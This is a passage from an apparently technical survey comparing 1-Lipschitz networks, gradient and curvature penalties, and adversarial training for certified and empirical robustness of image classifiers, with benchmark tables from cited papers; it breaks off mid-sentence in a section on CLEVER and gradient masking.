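For comparison, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained an ordinary ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters to 92.95% on CIFAR-10. Cisse and colleagues' ordinary wide ResNet reached 79.70% on CIFAR-100 in 2017. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 with about 26 million parameters reaches roughly 76%. The best 1-Lipschitz networks are therefore as accurate as ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, but 16 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 and about 19 points less accurate on ImageNet.

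These gaps understate the accuracy lost to global constraints, because the ordinary networks are much smaller and were trained without generated images. A LipNeXt with 64 million parameters, trained without them, reaches 81.5% on CIFAR-10, eleven points below the ResNet-18. The generated images also add outside information. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, point out that Hu and colleagues' previous network used generated images filtered by a model trained on 940 million images. LipNeXt takes its generated images from the same earlier work.

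Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. The largest LipNeXt model for CIFAR-10 certifies 81.7% of test images at a radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

### Progress since 2021

Leino and colleagues published their globally robust networks, known as GloRo, in 2021. The table traces the history from that year on CIFAR-10, without generated images. The figures come from Hu and colleagues' comparison:

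| Year | Network or layer type | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cayley transform | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 |
| 2022 | Almost-orthogonal layers | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| 2022 | Convex potential layers | 236 million | 78.5 | 64.4 | 33.0 |
| 2024 | LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |
| 2025 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
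| 2026 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |

LiResNet is a residual network whose training penalises the layerwise bound. Over five years, clean accuracy rose by about ten points and certified accuracy at the small radius by about twelve. The almost-orthogonal network from 2022 still has the highest certified accuracy at radius 108/255, but its clean accuracy is the lowest in the table.

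The type of layer explains little of this progress. Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of layer in the LiResNet architecture, training every version with the same loss and generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, even though memory limits forced them to use fewer layers of some kinds.

### How the loss sets the trade-off

Two numbers in the training loss determine how far a 1-Lipschitz network will give up accuracy for larger margins. They are the temperature τ, which here divides the scores (Béthune and colleagues' τ multiplies them), and an offset ξ, which training subtracts from the score of the correct class. With two classes and a margin M for the correct one, the loss is

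log(1 + e^(−(M − ξ)/τ))

and each example pulls on the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^((M − ξ)/τ)), up to a constant factor. Take one example that the network gets slightly wrong, with M = −0.1, and another that it gets right with M = 0.5. When ξ = 0, their pulls are:

| Temperature | Pull at M = −0.1 | Pull at M = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 1/32 | 0.96 | 0.0000001 |

At temperature 1, a safely classified example affects training almost as much as a misclassified one. At 1/32, it has almost no effect, so accuracy rises but margins stay small.

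The offset ξ sets a target for the margin M. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of M/√2, so ξ = 0.2 corresponds to a radius of 0.141. With τ = 1/32, an example contributes a large gradient until its margin is close to 0.2, and the gradient shrinks soon after that.

Raising the allowed Lipschitz constant has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If a network has constant L and trains at temperature 1, dividing its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network that trains at temperature 1/L. The predictions and the certified radii are identical. Chiron and colleagues used this to trace the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with networks based on ResNet-18. They also attacked each network with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at a Euclidean radius of 0.5:

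| Constant L | Equivalent temperature | Clean | Certified at 0.141 | Under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| 32 | 1/32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| 128 | 1/128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |
| No limit | – | 93.0 | – | 0.3 |

Raising L from 4 to 128 adds ten points of clean accuracy but loses nearly all the certificates. L = 1, the default in much software, is worse than L = 4 in every column. It requires such large margins that the network misclassifies many images it could otherwise have certified, which supports Béthune and colleagues' criticism of the default temperature.

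Certified accuracy falls much faster than accuracy under attack. At L = 128, the network certifies under 1% of images at a radius of 0.141, but it withstands AutoAttack on a third of images at a radius more than three times as large. Its bound has become too loose, relative to its margins, to prove the robustness it seems to have.

Chiron and colleagues' method, LiST, chooses the limit L automatically by calibrating the network, so that, for example, about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are right. After each pass through the training data, LiST uses held-out images to find the factor T by which the scores should be divided to make the confidence accurate, then divides L by T. An overconfident network has T above 1, so its limit tightens. From starting values between 0.01 and 10, L settled near 35 every time, with a spread of less than 3%.

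At that value the network reached 86.6% clean accuracy and 34.5% certified accuracy. In a separate run with the same constant, certified accuracy was only 25.8%. Calibration therefore leads to a point on the trade-off without strong certificates. When Chiron and colleagues added an offset of 3, LiST produced a network with 76.9% clean and 63.1% certified accuracy that was still well calibrated.

LipNeXt had lower clean accuracy on ImageNet when trained for a larger margin. Hu and colleagues trained the billion-parameter version once for a radius of 36/255 and once for a radius of 1, with different settings for each. Both networks are 1-Lipschitz, but clean accuracy was 55.9% for the first and 40.2% for the second. The second network certified 21.1% of images at radius 1.

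### The constraint without the margins

Prach and Lampert tested the constraint separately by training a single 1-Lipschitz architecture for two goals. Before computing the loss, they divided the score vector s by std(s) + t, where std(s) is the standard deviation of the scores and t is a constant. With t = 0, the size of the scores has no effect on the loss, so the loss does not penalize tiny margins. With t = 0.1, the network has to make its scores large compared with 0.1.

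| t | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 76.8 | 61.7 |

An ordinary convolutional network in the paper's experiments reached about 94% accuracy, so the constraint alone lowered accuracy by about one point. Accuracy fell by the remaining sixteen points when the loss function began to reward large scores. No tested value of t did well on both measures.

The training set-up may help explain why Chiron and colleagues' network remained more than four points below the ordinary ResNet even at L = 128. Prach and Lampert found that initialisation and normalisation account for most of the difference between architectures suited to clean accuracy and those suited to certificates. Starting each layer close to the identity map helps certified accuracy, while high clean accuracy requires random starting weights.

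Bounded networks can also achieve large margins on their training images. Prach and Lampert trained two 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes, without the usual random crops and flips, and with an offset of √2, which corresponds to a radius of 1. One, a plain fully connected network, certified nearly every training image at that radius. The underfitting that Huster and colleagues saw in 2018 came from ReLU networks with a penalty on the layerwise bound. With current layers and enough training, the problem on CIFAR-10 is that the margins do not generalize to test images.

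Lai and colleagues still blame limited capacity. They argue that a class of functions with a small Lipschitz constant L has low Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the class can fit random labels, and that low complexity prevents the average margin loss on the training set from falling far below the true error rate. Their inequality is correct but rules nothing out at realistic sizes. To do so, their bound on the complexity would have to be below one half. The bound is L times the average length of an input, divided by the margin. A CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of more than ten, even after subtracting the average colour, so with L = 1 and a margin of 0.2 the bound exceeds 50.

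The loss they derived from this argument works anyway. It multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class (after the offset and temperature) and β is a positive constant, so examples with wide margins contribute little. On ImageNet, this change alone raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6% at 36/255 and from 16.9% to 18.7% at 108/255, and clean accuracy also rose slightly. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, it improved BRONet's clean accuracy but slightly reduced its certified accuracy at 108/255.

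### Robust classification needs more data

An accurate and robust classifier probably exists for these datasets. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes, as Huster and colleagues did, and concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. It did not settle how to train such a classifier. Prach and Lampert take human vision as further evidence that one is achievable, because people recognise objects accurately and are not fooled by tiny changes to the pixels.

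They also proved that a robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn from the available data. In their construction, each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule φ assigns a label to each combination. The last coordinate equals the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

A learner can get perfect accuracy without knowing φ by reading the sign of the last coordinate. But an attacker can erase this coordinate with a change of size δ. A robust classifier therefore has to use the large coordinates, so it must learn φ one combination at a time. For 50,000 training examples, the proof uses d = 23, which gives about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and any learner can only guess on the rest.

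CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and trained networks on selected components only. The accuracies are for test images, in per cent:

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean | 1-Lipschitz network, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
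| All 3,072 | 100 | 94 | 62 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 |
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 31 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 35 |

An ordinary network can reach 85% accuracy using only the last 2,560 components, which contain 2% of the variance. The 1-Lipschitz network does no better than chance on the same components, because the differences between classes are too small to produce the required margin. The robust network therefore has to learn more from the high-variance components, which takes more examples.

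Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes through the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy. On CIFAR-100 and MNIST, the gains were smaller where accuracy was near chance or near 100%, so the curve is S-shaped. Longer training on a fixed dataset helped much less, and the benefit levelled off. Convolutional and fully connected networks did about equally well after long training, although convolutions are a great advantage in ordinary image classification.

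They tentatively explain the steady gain per doubling as follows. If the prediction for a test image depends mostly on the few training images nearest to it, the nth training image has a probability proportional to 1/n of being among those few. The sum of these probabilities grows like the logarithm of n. By the same reasoning, adding images until the neighbours are close enough is impractical. They estimate that a typical test image would have a neighbour at a distance of about 1 only with at least 10³¹ images.

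Generated images raise certified accuracy by less than five points per doubling of the data. The same LiResNet architecture certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 test images without them and 78.1% with four million of them. The data grew 81-fold, or 6.3 doublings, so each doubling added 1.3 points on average. Gains from more data shrink as accuracy rises, the network did not grow with the data, and generated images may be less informative than real photographs. Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks also gained less and less from generated images at a fixed network size. On ImageNet, two million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points.

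### Network size and optimisation

More parameters help only when there is enough data. Without generated images, the LipNeXt with 256 million parameters had higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the one with 64 million at radius 36/255, but lower at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues observed that scaling up further raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which they attributed to overfitting to a small dataset. With generated images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 79.2% to 81.7%.

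ImageNet has over a million training images, and larger networks still improve accuracy there without generated images. On a subset of 400 classes, Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels. Certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%, and neither showed signs of levelling off. Extra depth helped less, since going from 32 to 128 layers in a network with 2,048 channels added only 0.6 points of certified accuracy. So Prach and Lampert's conclusion that capacity is not the bottleneck holds for CIFAR-10 at its present size but does not extend to ImageNet.

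The known optimisation problems seem to lower accuracy by a percentage point or two. When Hu and colleagues left out the correction that makes LipNeXt's matrices exactly orthogonal again after every epoch, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%. Lai and colleagues found a similar range when they compared seven layer types. These tests compare only existing methods, so a much better way of training bounded networks could still exist.

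### Radii that cannot be compared

Certified results for 1-Lipschitz networks usually use an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, while results for adversarial training usually use an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The second number is smaller, but its ball reaches much further. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of

√3072 · 8/255 ≈ 1.74

which is more than twelve times the certified radius of 0.141. Conversely, a certificate of 0.141 covers a complete ℓ∞ ball only up to a change of 0.65/255 per value, less than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image. (Neither ball contains the other, because the ℓ2 ball allows a single value to change by as much as 36/255.)

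LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 81.7% therefore doesn't show that it is more robust than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which kept 46% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. LipNeXt's figure is proven, but only for changes smaller than those allowed in the PGD test.

Chiron and colleagues make a fairer comparison because they attacked both kinds of network in the same way. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 87.0% accuracy on clean images and 61.9% under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Their most robust LiST network had 76.9% and 53.0%. The adversarially trained network was about ten points more accurate on clean images and nine points more accurate under attack, but adversarial training gives no certificate.

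An ImageNet image at the usual resolution has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, so the same Euclidean radius allows each value to change only a seventh as much when the change is spread evenly.

### Transformers and segmentation

A small Lipschitz bound reduces accuracy far more in language models. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) replaced the parts of a transformer that have no finite Lipschitz constant and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They removed layer normalisation, used weighted averages for the residual connections and divided the attention scores by the dimension d instead of √d. The bound also requires a limit on the length of the token vectors.

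A transformer with two million parameters did well on Shakespeare's text. With a bound below 2, it predicted 60% of the held-out tokens correctly, and its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may have been poorly tuned. They then trained a model with 145 million parameters on web text:

| Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss |
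|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 | 5.05 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 | 3.57 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 | 3.28 |
| None (baseline) | 0.7 billion | 39.4 | 3.28 |

With a bound of 10, accuracy was little more than half the baseline's. Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is useless as a guarantee. The bound grows multiplicatively across layers once the weight norms exceed one, and it is probably very loose. On one large batch of text, the largest activation in the 10²⁶⁴ model was 160, against 148,480 in the baseline, but small activations alone do not prove that a network's output changes slowly with its input. These bounds measure changes in the token vectors by their root mean square, so they are not directly comparable with the constants for images.

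In semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, the main alternative to a Lipschitz bound is randomised smoothing. It classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes a vote and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, compared the two on street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, using a Lipschitz-constrained network for one and an unconstrained network for the other:

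| Radius | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz bound | 81.8 | 0.1 seconds |
| 0.10 | Randomised smoothing | 83.1 | 62 seconds |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 77.3 | 0.1 seconds |
| 0.17 | Randomised smoothing | 84.8 | 63 seconds |

The constrained network was about 600 times faster than smoothing, but at the larger radius it certified 7.5 percentage points fewer pixels. Massena and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing does better when there is time to process many noisy copies. Both radii are very small for images of this size. A perturbation of length 0.17 spread evenly over all three million values changes each one by about a fortieth of an 8-bit step.

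## What a penalty at a training point controls

A local penalty reduces the network's slope at the training inputs without setting a limit on any layer. An attacker can move an input anywhere in the ball around it, so how well the penalty protects a training input depends on how well the slope at the centre predicts the loss elsewhere in the ball.

### What to penalise and what it costs

The usual penalty is on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the right norm depends on the attack. To first order, an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε can raise the loss by up to ε times the gradient's Euclidean length. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can shift every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so it can raise the loss by up to ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Finlay and colleagues derive both results from the same linear approximation.

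One backward pass computes the gradient, but the optimiser also needs to know how the gradient changes with the weights. The standard method, double backpropagation, differentiates a second time through the first backward pass. Finlay and Oberman avoid this by taking the unit vector d in the gradient's direction, holding it fixed and penalising

((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)²

for a small step h. They found this about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

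The alternative is to penalise the Jacobian J of the class scores (logits). This matrix has one row per class, so computing it in full for an ImageNet network takes a thousand backward passes per image. Estimates from random vectors take much less computation. If each entry of a vector v is +1 or −1 at random, the squared length of Jᵀv equals, on average, the sum of the squared entries of J, and each product takes one backward pass. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) use similar products in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* to find the longest row, which belongs to the most sensitive class score. They report that penalising this length generalised better in image classification than earlier Jacobian penalties.

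### The term that the penalty leaves out

Let g be the gradient of the loss at x. If the loss is twice differentiable, then for every perturbation δ there is a number t between 0 and 1 with

ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + g·δ + ½ · δᵀH(x + tδ)δ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. For perturbations of length up to ε, the second term is at most ε‖g‖, and this is the term that the penalty reduces. The last term can reach ½νε², where ν is the largest curvature anywhere in the ball. A small gradient at x does not limit ν.

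Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, calculated how the two terms together determine robustness. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the prediction, and treat the loss as exactly quadratic near x, with largest curvature ν. The shortest perturbation that changes the prediction then has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

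and exactly this length if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. For c = 0.5 the formula gives these lengths:

| Gradient norm | No curvature | ν = 1 | ν = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.090 |
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 0.90 | 0.099 |
| 0 | unlimited | 1.00 | 0.100 |

Cutting the gradient to a tenth of its value makes the safe distance ten times longer when there is no curvature, but less than 10% longer when the curvature ν is 100. Even with a gradient of zero, the safe distance is only √(2c/ν).

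Curvature matters a great deal in ordinary networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. One FGSM step reduced its accuracy to 38.0%, and 20 PGD steps reduced it to 0.2%. After they fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, and the measured curvature had dropped sharply. The gradient at an image then predicted the loss well throughout the ball around it.

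Finlay and Oberman state a similar condition that also covers losses with kinks. They define ω(ε) as the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear estimate within distance ε, over all inputs. No perturbation of length up to ε changes the prediction if

(c − ω(ε)) / ‖g‖ ≥ ε

The classification loss encourages a large c and the penalty encourages a small ‖g‖, but ω(ε) remains. Their finite difference has some effect on ω(ε), because it measures the average slope over a distance h instead of the slope at a point. But they used h = 0.01, whereas an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can move a CIFAR image a Euclidean distance of 1.74.

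The argument for using the penalty in place of adversarial training also depends on curvature. It considers an attack that can choose a perturbation δ of any size to maximise the loss minus ‖δ‖²/(2s), where s sets the scale of the attack. If the curvature never exceeds C, the penalised loss with weight λ = s/(1 − sC) is an upper bound on the loss under this attack. The required weight is twice its zero-curvature value when C = 1/(2s), and the bound no longer exists at C = 1/s.

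*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that when every layer is smooth and 1-Lipschitz, the network's curvature is everywhere at most the sum of bounds for its layers. This supplies the missing term, but it reintroduces a global Lipschitz constraint.

### A small loss gradient can hide steep scores

The gradient of the loss is not a reliable measure of how fast the scores change. Take two classes, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−s)) and the score s(x) = x, with an example at x = 2 that belongs to the positive class. The gradient of the loss is the slope of the score times the probability assigned to the wrong class, up to sign. Multiplying the score by 5 has these effects:

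| | s(x) = x | s(x) = 5x |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the example | 2 | 10 |
| Slope of the score | 1 | 5 |
| Size of the loss gradient at the example | 0.119 | 0.00023 |
| Size of the loss gradient at the boundary | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Linear estimate of the distance to the boundary | 4.75 | about 3,050 |
| True distance to the boundary | 2 | 2 |

The loss gradient at the example falls by a factor of more than 500, although the score is now five times steeper and the boundary has not moved. The loss is almost flat around the example and rises sharply near the boundary, so the curvature has moved to where the penalty does not measure it.

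In this example, scaling up reduces the loss gradient, and so the penalty, only where the original score is above about 0.50. At lower scores, which include every misclassified example, it increases both. Mistakes on the training set therefore discourage large scores, but a network that classifies every training example with a large enough margin can lower both the classification loss and the penalty by scaling up.

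A penalty on the squared slope of the score would rise 25-fold in the same example, so it discourages this shortcut. Shrinking the scores lowers the penalty, however, so the classification loss has to keep the margins from shrinking too. Finlay and Oberman make a related point about the temperature of the final softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities. A high temperature shrinks the gradients, but it also pushes the probabilities towards equality, so a smaller rise in the loss is enough to change the prediction.

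### Why attacks can fail on such networks

ℓ∞ attacks such as FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry. With exact arithmetic, they would take the same steps in both versions of the two-class example. Computers round, however. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the correct class becomes exactly 1 once its score leads by about 17, and parts of the gradient then vanish. An attack that receives zeros has no direction to follow.

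Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD found few adversarial examples. After they divided all the scores by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, the same attack found many more.

They also proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. For a correctly classified image, it divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores and reverses the sign. Their test suite, AutoAttack, combines four attacks:

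- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, applied to the ordinary loss
- the same method applied to a targeted version of the scale-free loss
- FAB, which looks for a nearby point on the decision boundary
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times per image

Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 published classifiers. For 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than ten percentage points below the published figure.

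In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace such failures to rounding and to numbers too small for the computer to represent. Their attack keeps the ordinary loss but rescales the scores at every step according to the current gap between the top two. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it was stronger than attacks using the older losses.

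### Why the activation function matters

In a ReLU network, the gradient of each score with respect to the input is constant within a linear region and can jump at the region's edge. A gradient penalty at one input acts only on the slope of the region containing that input. For example, the function 2·max(0, x − 0.1) has a kink at x = 0.1, where its slope changes from 0 to 2. A squared-slope penalty at x = 0 is zero, and it stays zero if training moves the kink from 0.1 to 0.01. Once the kink passes x = 0, the penalty jumps to 4. Before the jump, the penalty's gradient with respect to the kink's position is zero, so the penalty does not stop gradient descent from moving the kink past x = 0.

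With a smooth activation, the penalty can act on a unit that would be inactive at the training point under ReLU. SiLU, which computes z/(1 + e^(−z)), looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner, and GELU has a similar shape. If SiLU replaces ReLU in the function above, the slope at x = 0 is 0.90, so the penalty acts on the unit before the input reaches 0.1. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern architectures.

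But a smooth function's gradient can still change sharply between nearby points if the weights are large. The function 2·SiLU(100(x − 0.1))/100 is smooth, yet its slope is about −0.0008 at x = 0 and almost exactly 2 at x = 0.2, because the large weight inside the SiLU makes the corner nearly as sharp as ReLU's.

The same difference affects curvature penalties. The second derivatives of a ReLU network's scores are zero almost everywhere, so penalising them at a training point would do nothing. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) uses GELU for this reason. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead measured curvature by comparing gradients at two points a finite distance apart, which can detect kinks between them.

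*Robustness as Architecture* (2025), a study of networks that rate image quality, found that smooth activations gave no strong protection alone but sometimes improved defences based on training. The smoothest activation is not always best, either. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply the activation bends in adversarially trained networks. Accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. SiLU's is 0.5, so the best activations were closer to ReLU than SiLU is. They trained each setting only once, but the range was similar for two architectures, two datasets and three kinds of adversarial training.

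An earlier study, *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), found that low curvature prevents much of the late-training drop in robust accuracy on new images, even for activations with kinks. Both studies used attacked images, so neither measures how smoothness affects a penalty on clean images.

### The ImageNet test

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested a gradient penalty at a scale where earlier versions had not competed with adversarial training. They started from a pretrained Swin transformer, an image classifier with GELU activations, and trained it on ImageNet for 100 epochs. Their loss added the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient to the classification loss, and training never used attacked images. The comparison network had the same starting point and underwent PGD-3 adversarial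 training, which attacks each batch with three PGD steps. They tested both networks with AutoAttack at three ℓ∞ radii (accuracies in per cent):

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| PGD-3 adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

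At a radius of 4/255, training with the penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with about 60% of the computation. It needed five passes through the network per batch, compared with eight for PGD-3 and two for ordinary training. A larger penalty weight raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy to about 76%.

To isolate the role of the activation, they took a pretrained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU and briefly fine-tuned each version to recover its accuracy. They then trained every version for 50 epochs with each method:

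| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Replacing ReLU with GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy under the penalty but only one point under adversarial training. With ReLU, even clean accuracy collapsed, so the main problem was that the optimiser could not minimise the penalised loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to jumps in the gradient. They say training also needed an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate, which may explain some earlier failures.

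Gradient penalties can still be useful with ReLU. In 2019, Finlay and Oberman trained a ReLU network on CIFAR-10 with their finite-difference penalty. It had 91% clean accuracy and 41% accuracy under a suite of attacks at 8/255, compared with 84% and 54% for an adversarially trained network. Their step of length h can cross kinks, so the penalty may have given the optimiser information about nearby slope changes that an exact gradient lacks. On ImageNet, however, their most robust ReLU network had a top-5 accuracy (the share of images with the right class among the five highest scores) of only 4% at 8/255.

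### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Penalising the loss gradient can make gradient-based attacks unreliable, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran further checks. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised the success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08. The penalised network had 63.59% accuracy on adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% under a direct 100-step PGD attack. If the penalty had merely hidden the gradients, the transferred examples would probably have reduced accuracy more than the direct attack did. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation radius grew.

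Results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. At 8/255, the penalised network's accuracy fell seven points, from 46.66% under PGD to 39.60% under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell almost as much, from 48.85% to 42.05%, so PGD overstated the robustness of both networks about equally. The penalised network was eight points more accurate on clean images, but the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline, with a clean accuracy of only 69.81%.

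### What happened to the curvature

The penalty reduced curvature at the images, although the loss had no curvature term. Measured at ImageNet validation images, the average spectral norm of the Hessian was about a million after ordinary training, 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 after adversarial training. The average gradient length was 0.31 for both the penalized and the adversarially trained network.

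The penalised and adversarially trained networks differed inside the ball. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved from each image towards an adversarial example and found that the penalised network's curvature rose sharply after a short distance, followed by its gradient and its loss. For random perturbations within the ball, its average deviation from linearity was 2.3 times that of the adversarially trained network. This fits the second-order expansion, in which the first-order term dominates near the image and curvature matters more farther away. The penalised network's robust accuracy was only 0.42 percentage points lower than the adversarially trained network's at 1/255, but 4.54 points lower at 4/255.

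But average curves like these do not fully explain robust accuracy. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared two adversarially trained networks whose average losses at the end of a 20-step attack differed by only 0.052, and found that this difference did not reliably indicate which network was more robust.

The direction of the gradient seems to matter as well as its size. In a separate run, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the Swin network to concentrate the gradients of its class scores on the edges in each image, without penalising the size of the gradients. The network kept 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

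### Related results from 2025 and 2026

No direct replication of the ImageNet result seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest later studies test other penalties or much smaller networks.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) found a similar dependence on distance with a penalty that takes no derivative with respect to the input. On MNIST, the penalty roughly matched PGD training for ℓ2 perturbations up to 2% in relative size, but was almost 16 points behind at 15%.

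*Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias* penalises only the rapidly varying part of the input gradient, because adversarial perturbations often look like fine-grained noise. This more than doubled a ResNet-18's robustness on CIFAR-10 as measured with PGD, but PGD can overestimate the robustness of networks with small gradients.

Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, included an ordinary input-gradient penalty in 960 training runs with small fully connected networks. The penalty raised average accuracy from 76.27% to 76.36%, while spectral normalisation reached 76.43%. On the noisier half of the datasets, average accuracy was 74.42% with neither method, 74.61% with the gradient penalty and 75.30% with spectral normalisation. The noise included wrong training labels and random sensor errors but no attacks, so the results do not directly measure adversarial robustness.

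### Freedom away from the examples

Martnishn objects that spectral normalisation constrains every layer uniformly, regardless of where the harmful sensitivity arises. But a local penalty does not limit the slope where there are no training examples. Suppose two examples with opposite labels lie at x = −1 and x = 1. The function 10·tanh(5x) gives them scores of almost −10 and 10. Its slope is 0.009 at both examples and 50 halfway between them. A penalty on the slope at the examples hardly affects this function, whereas a global slope limit of 1 would rule it out.

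The steeper function does not move the boundary further from the examples. Leaving the slope between examples unpenalised makes training easier and allows a wider choice of architecture. The penalty requires no special layers and can be applied to standard attention, which has no finite global Lipschitz constant. The penalised Swin network classified 77.78% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 57.0% for the largest LipNeXt, although only LipNeXt's predictions come with certificates. Whether the unpenalised slope between examples does harm depends on where new inputs fall.

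### Goodfellow's staircase

Measuring the gradient at many points in the ball instead of one might seem to close the gap. CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng and colleagues published in 2018, does this by estimating the local Lipschitz constant from gradient norms at random points near the input. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a counterexample. Put the staircase function

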